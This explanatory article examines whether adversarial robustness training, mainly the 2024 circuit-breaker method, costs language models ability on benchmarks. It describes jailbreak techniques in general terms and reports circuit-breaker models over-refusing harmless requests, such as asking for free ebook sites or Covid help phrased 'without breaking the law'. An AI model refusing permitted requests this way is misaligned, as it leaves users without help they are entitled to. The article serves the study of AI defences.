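# Do language models keep their abilities on new tasks after adversarial robustness training?

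## What robustness training changes and how lost ability is measured

Adversarial robustness training is a family of methods for making a language model harder to misuse. A developer takes a finished chat model, corrupts its inputs or internal states so that it misbehaves, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that fix how it computes) until it behaves well anyway. This is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small, specialised set of examples. The model also uses these weights for arithmetic, programming and translation, so the training can weaken abilities that have nothing to do with safety. Developers of these defences usually report almost no loss of ability, but whether they are right depends a good deal on which abilities they tested. Most of the published evidence comes from open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B,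 and may not carry over to much larger ones.

A jailbreak is an input or other manipulation that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. It can be a role-play story, a string of odd characters that an optimisation program found, or the original request translated into another language.

Jailbreaks easily defeat ordinary refusal training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate was 12.4% when they simply asked, and 84.9% when they also wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary fine-tuning is too shallow and mostly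 suppresses a harmful ability rather than removing it. Developers therefore train models against the attacks themselves, hoping the models will keep refusing when attacked.

### The objective the methods share

The methods differ in what they alter (the text, the numerical embedding of the text, the hidden activations), but the main ones minimise a sum of two terms. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write it in a form that makes the structure easy to see. Leaving out how they collect their harmful prompts, it is:

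$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful }(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain set}}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful answer to it, $y_{\text{refusal}}$ a refusal, $\theta$ the current weights and $\theta_0$ the weights before robustness training. In each round, an attack step searches for the alteration $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible relative to the refusal. A training step then changes $\theta$ to reduce that relative likelihood.

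The other term is computed only on harmless examples, called the retain set. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) have drifted from the original model's, and it is zero when the two agree. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of drift on harmless text and progress on harmful text. Without a term like this, the model could satisfy the attack term by refusing everything or writing nonsense.

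Other papers follow the same plan with different components. Zou and colleagues apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Their harmful-side term shrinks as the activations behind harmful text turn away from their original direction, and reaches zero once old and new are at right angles. Their retain-side term is the distance between old and new activations on harmless examples. To preserve harmless behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated robustness training with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations for Llama-2, and used the KL penalty for Llama-3. They found that the penalty generally worked better. That seems natural if the aim is to preserve ability, since ordinary fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever text is in the dataset, while the penalty keeps it close to its former behaviour.

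Before anyone adversarially trained a language model, researchers had reason to expect that it would lose some ability. Adversarial training was developed in image classification, where it teaches a classifier to give the same label after an attacker slightly changes the pixels. It made classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Zou and colleagues, citing the 2019 paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, say the field widely accepts this trade-off as unavoidable. It was unclear whether the trade-off would also apply to language models. An image classifier has to be robust on the same task that the accuracy test measures, because it must still label a cat as a cat under attack. A language model, as Hu and colleagues explain, has to avoid producing harmful text, whatever the prompt. The attack term in its training objective therefore contains only harmful requests,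 so a defence might not reduce ability on ordinary tasks. However, the same weights handle both kinds of request, and R2D2, an earlier defence trained on optimised attack text, did lower the model's score on a chat benchmark.

### What the retain term leaves open

If two sets of weights behave identically on every harmful training request and every retain example, the loss above has the same value for both, even if only one set still lets the model debug a Python program. The loss therefore does not steer training toward the weights that keep this ability.

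Abilities outside the retain set often still survive, for indirect reasons. Training is short (150 steps in the case of Zou and colleagues), and a model that processes ordinary conversation as it did before will probably process much other text the same way too. Researchers call this transfer, and its extent has to be measured.

Some of the clearest measurements of lost ability come from outside robustness training. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, a new Chinese classification task and then tested it on four older tasks that were not part of the training. Training on the new task alone lowered mean accuracy on those four by 4.34 percentage points. Adding examples of one other old task only reduced the fall to 3.99 points, but adding examples of four other old tasks produced a gain of 0.86 points,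 so the range of old tasks included mattered far more than whether any were included.

Cho and colleagues' result is limited evidence about robustness training, partly because their models are smaller and their training had a different purpose. The retained tasks were also similar to the held-out ones. The four retained tasks were three question-answering or commonsense tests and a set of arithmetic word problems, and the four held-out tasks were three more commonsense or science-question tests and another set of arithmetic word problems. It is much harder to know whether a set of chat conversations would protect a model's ability to write a long proof or fix a bug across several files.

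Zou and colleagues write that results generally improve when the retain data match the domains one wants to keep. They added function-calling examples to the retain set for their tests of function calling (the model operating software tools through structured commands), and conversations about images for a model that also takes images. This suggests that they did not want to rely on transfer from dissimilar retain data either. Their scores on these tests are therefore evidence about tasks with their own retain data, not about off-distribution tasks, meaning tasks unlike anything in the retain set or in the benchmarks used to tune the defence. The choice of retain data can also affect scores on the standard tests. In an ablation in the same paper, removing the examples of refusals from Llama-3's retain set made the model more robust but lowered its capability scores.

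### What is in the retain set

Many of these papers use UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. Ding, Chen and colleagues built it by having one copy of ChatGPT play the user and another play the assistant (*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, 2023). Its 1,468,352 dialogues average 3.8 turns and 1,467 tokens, and they cover three areas: questions about the world, creative and practical writing, and help with an existing piece of text.

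Papers on robustness training often use UltraChat200k, a smaller version of UltraChat. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first trained a chat model on all of UltraChat, but it made capitalisation mistakes and began its answers to plain questions with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences". They corrected the capitalisation and filtered out the unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues. Hu and colleagues use UltraChat200k as their retain set, following earlier work.

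UltraChat is a decent record of what people ask a chatbot in an ordinary week, but it leaves out much of what a model can do. It contains little code or translation. "Programs and Code" is one of twenty types of text in two of the three sectors, and translation is one of several things the simulated user may request in the third. The recipe has no step for generating tool calls or whole conversations in other languages. A typical dialogue is 1,467 tokens including all turns, or two or three printed pages, so the set gives a model no practice with a hundred-page contract or codebase. The 2023 ChatGPT models that wrote it answered more or less directly, so it also has no examples of the reasoning that later models produce, which can run to thousands of tokens before an answer.

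Zou and colleagues also put XSTest into the retain set. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Each is a single English sentence. Training on these questions is a sensible way to keep a model from refusing too often, but it makes XSTest a poor test of that model. As Hu and colleagues note, a good score then probably reflects the training data and not general good judgement.

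### The usual tests

Claims that a defence preserved a model's abilities rest mostly on five measurements.

- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice exam with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects.
- MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced, has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, and a strong model (originally GPT-4) grades the answers from 1 to 10.
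- GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, created it and score only the final answer.
- The Open LLM Leaderboard average, in the version these papers use, is the mean score on MMLU, GSM8K and four short-answer tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).
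- XSTest gives the share of its 250 safe questions that the model agrees to answer.

The leaderboard average combines six tests, and in five of them the model only chooses among given options. GSM8K is the only one where it has to write out a solution. Because GSM8K counts for a sixth of the total, a six-point fall there lowers the average by one point. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, switched to six other tests in June 2024 and has since archived the project. Cobbe and colleagues say that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem in GSM8K. Researchers who use it to check for lost ability can run the official test split of 1,319 problems, as in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026). That is enough problems for a fairly steady score, but they test a narrow skill.

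MT-Bench is the only test on the list in which the model writes code, and it has ten coding questions. Its grader can also make mistakes where lost ability would matter. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, presenting each pair in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it was also shown a reference solution. Sheshadri and colleagues use a single-turn version without the follow-up questions.

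Averages also let gains cancel out losses. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical question answering and tracked each of its answers on the four held-out tasks. Mean accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Some of this is surely churn, since any small update can flip answers the model was nearly guessing on, and churn would produce near-equal changes in both directions. But a model that had lost one skill and gained another could show the same flat average, and only the item-by-item record can help tell the two cases apart.

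### Wrong, refused or in the wrong format

Benchmark scoring usually counts refusals, and correct answers in an unexpected format, as failures. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems before robustness training and scores 72 afterwards. It may have got eight more problems wrong. It may have refused ten problems at random and solved 72 of the other 90, the same success rate as before. Or it may have solved 80 again but written eight of the answers in a format the scoring program did not recognise. Only the first case is a capability loss, meaning a fall in the share of attempted tasks the model does correctly. That share is the number of correct answers, in any format, divided by the number of attempts. Refusals are seldom random, though, and a model that mostly refuses problems it would have got wrong scores higher on this measure without having improved. It is therefore safer to compare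 the original and retrained models on the problems both attempted.

XSTest, by contrast, counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so it measures willingness rather than skill. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) and 14% without it. The weights were the same both times, so the difference can't be due to lost ability. They also found many partial refusals, in which the model declines and then answers anyway. A program that searches for phrases of refusal, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues measure compliance, may count such a reply as a refusal, while a program that checks only the final number would mark it correct. The circuit-breaker models that Zou and colleagues trained may break off into incoherent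 text without any phrase of refusal, so Zou and colleagues also checked perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

Format errors are a less familiar cause of lost accuracy, and they can account for a good part of a small loss. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about teaching models to reason in Greek and not about robustness, one retrained model lost 2.2 points of accuracy on English questions. Half of that loss came from the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. If a robustness paper reports a drop of one or two points without the researchers having read the failed answers, format errors could easily be part of the cause.

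Sometimes a model gives more wrong answers after fine-tuning but keeps the ability under other settings. *Enemray* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned from Gemma 4 E4B for Hassaniya, the Arabic of Mauritania. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell from 88.4% to 74.4%. The fine-tuned model tended to write the function straight away, while the original more often worked through the problem in code comments first. With reasoning mode on, the fine-tuned model scored 87.8%. This comparison slightly favors the fine-tuned model, because the original scored 88.4% without reasoning and might also have improved with it. Still, most of the 14-point drop seems to come from the change in how the model approaches problems, and testing it only without reasoning would have made the drop look like a loss of programming skill.

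## Representation rerouting: the circuit-breaker models of 2024

Zou and colleagues introduced representation rerouting (RR) in June 2024. They call the resulting models circuit-breaker models because the training aims to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. RR doesn't search for attacks during training, so it drops the $\delta$ from the general objective. They reason that an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through much the same internal states to write the harmful answer, so disrupting those states should be enough.

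They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, both small models by current standards, and published the scores for each benchmark separately as well as the averages.

### The two datasets

Alongside the retain set, training uses a set of harmful examples called the circuit breaker set. To build it, Zou and colleagues prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers across many categories. They discarded examples that shared too much wording with HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they later used to test the models.

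Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request may activate its refusal behaviour instead of the processes that the training should disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples to its training that contained only the harmful answer, without the request.

The retain set for both models contains UltraChat and XSTest, and Llama-3's also contains refusals of harmful requests. Training runs for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, so the model sees at most 2,400 harmless examples. Even if all of them came from UltraChat, that would be about one in 600 of the 1.47 million dialogues that Ding and colleagues generated. If abilities survive this training, it can't be because the model was trained on examples of them all.

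### The loss, step by step

Write $h_0(x)$ for the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h(x)$ for those of the model in training. At step $t$ of $T$, the procedure takes a harmful example $x_s$ and a harmless one $x_r$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h(x_s)\cdot h_0(x_s)}{\|h(x_s)\|\,\|h_0(x_s)\|}\right)+c_r\,\big\|h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\big\|_2$$

$$c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

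The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and negative beyond that. Training starts from a copy of the original model, so the cosine starts at 1, and reducing the loss turns the activations away from their original direction.

The rerouting loss is cut off at zero, so it stops pushing the new activations for a harmful example away from the old ones once the two are at right angles. Without the cut-off, training would keep turning the new activations until they pointed the opposite way, and it would keep changing the weights for harmful examples it had already dealt with. Harmless tasks use the same weights, so the cut-off probably protects the model's ability on those tasks, though Zou and colleagues did not test the loss without it.

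The cosine does not depend on the length of the activation vectors. Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew much larger once circuit breaking set in, although nothing in the loss rewards this. The retain term is the Euclidean distance between the old and new activations on harmless text, so it penalises changes in length as well as direction.

During training, the rerouting weight $c_s$ falls linearly from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while the retain weight $c_r$ rises linearly from 0 to $\alpha/2$. Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral.

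We can't judge from the coefficients alone how much ability the method protects. They seem to favour robustness heavily, since the retain weight never exceeds the rerouting weight. But the retain term has little to correct in the first few steps, when the model is still almost identical to the original. The two terms also have different scales, because the cosine cannot exceed 1 while the distance has no upper limit, so equal weights don't mean equal influence.

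The rerouting loss uses activations from layers 10 and 20. The trainable weights are LoRA adapters, small matrices added alongside the original weights, which stay fixed. Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and left the later layers unchanged, so if a harmless text produces the same activations as before at the end of layer 20, the model's output will be exactly the same. Keeping the activations close enough to the originals on the retain examples therefore preserves the model's output on those examples. Its output on other texts depends on how well this transfers. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

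### Scores on each benchmark

Zou and colleagues tested the models' abilities on MT-Bench and the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the leaderboard scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama-3-8B before | after RR | change | Mistral-7B before | after RR | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | −0.6 | 59.1 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.0 | 61.4 | −0.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 | +0.1 |
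| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 76.8 | −1.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 | −2.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 67.0 | +0.2 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.7 | +0.8 | 76.8 | 77.4 | +0.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.5 | −0.1 | 42.9 | 44.1 | +1.2 |
| Leaderboard average | 68.8 | 68.3 | −0.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 0.0 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | −0.05 | 7.60 | 7.53 | −0.07 |

Zou and colleagues report "a performance dip of less than 1%" in these tests. As a share of the original score, Llama-3 lost 0.7% on the leaderboard average and 0.6% on MT-Bench, while Mistral lost nothing on the average and 0.9% on MT-Bench. The less-than-1% figure also holds for ten of the twelve individual leaderboard results. The exceptions are both on HellaSwag, where Llama-3 lost 2.3% of its score and Mistral 2.6%.

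The drops in MT-Bench score are too small to mean much. The grader scores only 160 replies, so a drop of 0.05 in the average score is eight points in total, which a single reply falling from 9 to 1 would explain. The Llama-3 circuit-breaker model also refuses harmless requests somewhat more often than the original model, so refusals may explain some of the lost points.

The 0.6-point falls on MMLU and ARC are harder to judge, and could be chance or a slight real loss. Zou and colleagues state in their NeurIPS author checklist that they provide no error bars. They also give only one set of scores per model, so readers cannot tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

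They also ran RR on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, with adapters in only three layers. Its score on MMMU, a test of understanding images and text together, went from 34.7 to 34.2, and its score on LLaVA-Wild, a test of conversation about images, went from 79.2 to 79.3. Giving the original model a safety prompt that asked it to refuse harmful questions lowered its LLaVA-Wild score to 75.9. However, LLaVA-Wild was close to the retain data used for this model.

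### School arithmetic held up

The GSM8K result is the best evidence in the table that models can keep their abilities on tasks outside the retain set. If Zou and colleagues used the official test split of 1,319 problems, Llama-3 solved about one fewer problem after RR, and Mistral about 16 more.

None of UltraChat's three sectors is devoted to mathematics, and the rest of the retain set consists of short safety questions and refusals. Zou and colleagues also seem not to have used GSM8K to design the method. They chose their training settings using attack examples from HarmBench and measured ability with MT-Bench when comparing design choices. GSM8K is therefore about as close to an off-distribution task as any on the leaderboard. It also requires the model to write out its solutions, so refusals and badly formatted answers would have lowered the score too.

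The steady score makes a large loss on Llama-3 unlikely, but the model could still have lost a point or two. With 1,319 problems, two equally able models could easily differ by up to about three points by chance.

The prompt may also help the model. Each GSM8K prompt on the leaderboard includes five example problems, according to *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026). Their worked solutions show the model how to lay out its reasoning. A retrained model that had stopped working step by step, as the Hassaniya model seems to have done on programming problems, might start again after seeing these examples and score as before. It would not get this help from a user who types only the question.

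The problems are also short, and a model can write the solution in a paragraph. If chat data protect that skill in an 8-billion-parameter model, we can reasonably expect them to protect similar skills in models of similar size, but we can infer little from the result about longer work or larger models.

### HellaSwag fell on both models

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) takes its passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Each question offers the real continuation and three that a language model wrote. The researchers used a classifier to filter out false continuations that were easy to spot, so that the rest would fool machines. People still choose correctly about 95.6% of the time.

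The dataset has 10,000 validation questions and 10,000 test questions, so on either set a fall of 1.8 points means about 180 more wrong answers, and a fall of 2.2 points means about 220. Even if we treat the scores before and after training as coming from separate samples of questions, the falls are about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) for Llama-3 and four times for Mistral. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, but Zou and colleagues trained the two models separately, and both lost about the same amount on the same test.

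Refusals and formatting can't explain the fall either, because the model writes nothing in this test. The scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four continuations and takes the most probable as its answer. So the fall is a real loss of capability, though a small one.

Zou and colleagues do not discuss why HellaSwag scores fell. About two thirds of the benchmark's questions come from WikiHow's step-by-step instructions, and many harmful answers take the same form, so training that disrupts instructions for a crime may slightly disturb how the model handles instructions in general. The scores may also have fallen because HellaSwag uses captions and web articles, while the retain set is mostly chat. However, WinoGrande isn't chat either, and both models improved on it. Zellers and colleagues report separate scores for the captions and the WikiHow passages. The same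 breakdown for the circuit-breaker models would help test the first explanation.

The leaderboard average barely reflects these changes. Mistral lost a total of 2.4 points on HellaSwag and MMLU but gained 2.1 across the other four tests, so its six-test average changed by only 0.05 points and remained 65.4 to one decimal place. Llama-3's average fell by half a point, mostly because of HellaSwag, but the average alone makes this look like a general decline.

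Few users would notice a two-point loss in choosing plausible endings, but it can be distinguished from chance because it occurred on one of the two largest leaderboard tests. The same loss would have been hard to detect on GSM8K, which has about an eighth as many questions.

### More robust variants scored lower

Zou and colleagues also varied parts of the method and recorded the average attack success rate over six attacks and the MT-Bench score.

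| Model and variant | Attack success rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3: RR as published | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3: no refusals in the retain set | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3: no harmful answers without requests | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3: rerouting towards random vectors | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral: RR as published | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral: rerouting towards random vectors | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Mistral: RMU loss | 2.8 | 7.1 |

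The RMU loss, which comes from an earlier method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, pushes activations towards one fixed random direction. It failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, it more than halved the attack success rate compared with representation rerouting, but lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.4.

Differences of 0.1 on MT-Bench are probably noise, but the larger differences suggest a trade-off between robustness and capability. The most robust variant of each model also had the lowest MT-Bench score, and Zou and colleagues note the same tendency on Mistral for losses that use random vectors. RR may well offer a better compromise than the alternatives, but the fact that it loses little capability partly reflects how far Zou and colleagues chose to push robustness. A developer who wanted a lower attack success rate from the same approach would probably lose more capability.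 The robustness gain also looks smaller now, since Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original paper had overstated it.

Dropping the refusals from Llama-3's retain set lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7, six times the drop that RR caused in the published version. This is surprising, because MT-Bench doesn't consist of harmful requests and the retain set still included ordinary chat. Zou and colleagues say that refusal examples help the model keep its abilities, but they don't explain how. Perhaps rerouting without these examples also disturbs the activations behind refusals, and ordinary answers share some of them. The comparison covers only MT-Bench, so we don't know whether scores on GSM8K or HellaSwag would have fallen too.

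Zou and colleagues also tested how far rerouting spreads by training models on one category of harm at a time and attacking them in all six. A Llama-3 model trained only on cybercrime answered 4.4% of cybercrime requests but 80.1% of misinformation requests, so rerouting had little effect on Llama-3 far from its training examples. This gives some reason to expect that rerouting also leaves distant harmless tasks unaffected, which fits the steady GSM8K score. But the connection is loose, because the same cybercrime training spread much further on Mistral, which answered only 9.4% of misinformation requests, and Mistral also kept its arithmetic ability.

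### Cygnet

The paper includes a third model, Cygnet, which is both more robust than the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and better on most tests.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | with RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.6 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.0 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
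| Leaderboard average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

Cygnet's average attack success rate was 0.8%, against 3.8% for Llama-3 with representation rerouting alone and 38.1% for the original Llama-3. Zou and colleagues present this as convincing evidence that developers can improve robustness and ability together.

Cygnet is much weaker evidence about how circuit breakers affect a model's abilities, because it combines them with other methods of controlling the model's internal representations. Gray Swan, the company that develops it, refers on its product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, to "a set of state-of-the-art techniques" without naming them. Rerouting alone lowered HellaSwag by 1.8 points, while Cygnet scored 4.0 points above the original model, so something else in Cygnet must have raised the score. The gains were also uneven, with TruthfulQA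 accounting for 8.3 of the 18.8 points gained across the six tests and no change on MMLU.

Extra training can hide a loss. If circuit breakers lowered Cygnet's score on some skill by two points and the other methods raised it by five, the table would show a gain of three. Measuring the loss would require comparing Cygnet with a version that had the same extra training but no circuit breakers, and Zou and colleagues report no such comparison.

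Gray Swan claimed in its July 2024 launch notice that Cygnet "maintains the key capabilities of its base model", while on its product page it claims better mathematics, coding and reasoning. The company sells access to Cygnet, and nine of the paper's ten authors list Gray Swan as an affiliation. These interests are not a reason to doubt the scores, but they are a reason to want the missing comparison from someone outside the company.

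## Refusal of harmless requests by the circuit-breaker models

A few days after Gray Swan published the code and weights of the circuit-breaker models, a research group called Confirm Labs tested the Llama-3 version on harmless requests. The benchmark scores are little evidence of how a model handles such requests, because most of the leaderboard tests give it no way to refuse. Zou and colleagues had written that circuit breakers impose "almost no penalty on standard capability", which can be true even if the model refuses many more harmless requests than before. But over-refusal is relevant to the broader claim in their abstract that the method works "without sacrificing utility".

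### 500 requests from WildChat

Zou and colleagues had checked for over-refusal themselves, using 500 English, non-toxic requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a large corpus of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Llama-3 refused 11 of them (2.2%) before representation rerouting (RR) and 31 (6.2%) after, an increase that is very unlikely to be chance. Mistral refused 10 (2.0%) before and 17 (3.4%) after, which could easily be chance.

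"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" acknowledges that the circuit-breaker models refuse more harmless requests than the original models, but notes that other models refuse far more. The adversarially trained R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

For the ordinary models, Zou and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. For the circuit-breaker models, they also used perplexity to catch incoherent replies. The extra check makes sense, but it means the refusal rates for the two groups were measured differently. If the perplexity check also flagged some odd but valid answers, the real increase in refusals is smaller than the reported one.

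### The same model on OR-Bench

The Confirm Labs post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reports a much larger increase. On or-bench-80k, a large set of harmless prompts, Llama-3 refused 4% before RR and 38.5% after.

OR-Bench is designed to provoke over-refusal. According to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote harmful prompts, rewrote them into harmless prompts that still sound toxic, and filtered the results for prompts that a model is likely to refuse.

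A commenter on the post asked why the circuit-breaker model refused much less than Claude 3 Opus on WildChat when it had looked so bad on OR-Bench. A Confirm Labs researcher then ran five models on both datasets, using 200 WildChat requests and labeling the refusals with GPT-4o.

| Model | Refused on WildChat (%) | Refused on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 9 | 38.5 |
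| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The WildChat column roughly matches what Zou and colleagues found, so the disagreement comes from the prompts and not from a counting mistake. The researcher read every WildChat request that at least one of the five models had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with danger. For example, the Claude models declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote it. Some "refusals" were requests for clarification, and a fair number were labelling errors. Claude 3 Opus is therefore a poor baseline for the circuit-breaker model. It refused more often than the circuit-breaker model on WildChat, largely because Anthropic had set limits unrelated to danger, but about a quarter as often on prompts that only sound harmful.

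A few of the WildChat refusals looked like the OR-Bench ones. For example, when a user asked for two websites with free ebooks, Llama-3's answer included Project Gutenberg, while the circuit-breaker model refused. The researcher had the impression that RR caused the same kind of increase in refusals on both sets, and that OR-Bench has a higher proportion of the prompts that trigger these refusals.

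A rough calculation suggests that refusals of sensitive-sounding requests don't fully explain the 4-point increase that Zou and colleagues measured on WildChat. If RR adds 34.5 points of refusal on such requests, as on OR-Bench, and none on the rest, about 12% of their WildChat requests would have to sound that sensitive. This seems high for a sample they had already filtered for toxicity. Either the model also refuses some ordinary requests, or the perplexity check slightly inflated the count.

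### Sensitivity to words such as "illegal"

The Confirm Labs researcher suspected that RR had made the model react to particular words instead of judging the whole request. Adding a phrase like "without breaking the law" to harmless requests made the model wrongly refuse many of them. It would not help a user who had Covid, could barely breathe, and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond when a user said their neighbour was a drug dealer who liked guns and explosives, whereas the original Llama-3 expressed concern.

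In the harmful training examples, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's request as well as the answer. The model therefore also learned to change its activations in response to the wording of harmful requests. A harmless request with the same wording may set off the same change and lead the model to refuse.

The reader objected that word matching was "very far from" a full explanation, because the model correctly refuses to say how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no obvious trigger word, and also refuses harmful requests translated into French. This is a good argument that the model does more than match words, but it does little to explain away the mistaken refusals, since a model that recognises veiled threats can still overreact to the word "illegal". The evidence for the word-matching hypothesis is also thin, because it consists of a few prompts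 that one person made up, with no count of how often such phrases cause a refusal.

### Does OR-Bench resemble real use?

The same reader suggested that people may care more about data like WildChat than data like OR-Bench. Another commenter thought it acceptable for a model to reject a request as suspicious as one for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". Hardly anyone writes like that, so a model that refuses only such prompts would inconvenience almost nobody.

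The researcher replied that developers should consider separately which requests a model refuses and how hard it is for an attacker to get around those refusals. The two are easy to confuse because the simplest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more. An increase in refusals of borderline requests therefore makes the gain in robustness look less impressive, even if few users make such requests. The researcher still called the circuit-breaker paper a major step forward.

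The WildChat rate estimates how often an average user meets a refusal, which the 38.5% figure does not. OR-Bench is a better test of whether the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. This matters a good deal to nurses, security engineers and teachers, who ask sensitive questions every day. An average over all users hides how often the model refuses these users. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a realistic test prompt about programmes that teach children about the danger of molestation.

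### XSTest was in the retain set

XSTest measures refusal of harmless requests, but it can't serve as an unseen test for the released circuit-breaker models because it was part of their retain set.

To measure how much this helped, Kim and colleagues retrained the same two base models with the original procedure but without XSTest, then used an automatic grader to check how many of its safe questions the models answered. The retrained Llama-3 answered slightly fewer than the released version, and the retrained Mistral answered far fewer because it had learned to respond with gibberish. Training on XSTest therefore probably raised Llama-3's compliance only a little, although the two Llama-3 models come from separate training runs and may differ for other reasons too. Kim and colleagues report these results only as points on a chart.

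In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the released circuit-breaker models on XSTest and on the harmless part of WildJailbreak, a couple of hundred requests that look like jailbreak attempts but ask for nothing harmful. They also retrained RR and compared both versions with their own method, RepBend, which pushes harmful activations away from the original ones and adds a KL penalty on harmless text. GPT-4 scored the replies, and higher scores are better.

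| Model | XSTest (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, released RR | 85.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, retrained RR | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RepBend | 84.1 | 89.2 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.8 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B, released RR | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| Mistral-7B, retrained RR | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RepBend | 84.9 | 93.6 |

On XSTest alone, the released Llama-3 model looks slightly better than the original, but its compliance fell by almost 40 points on the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which it had not seen.

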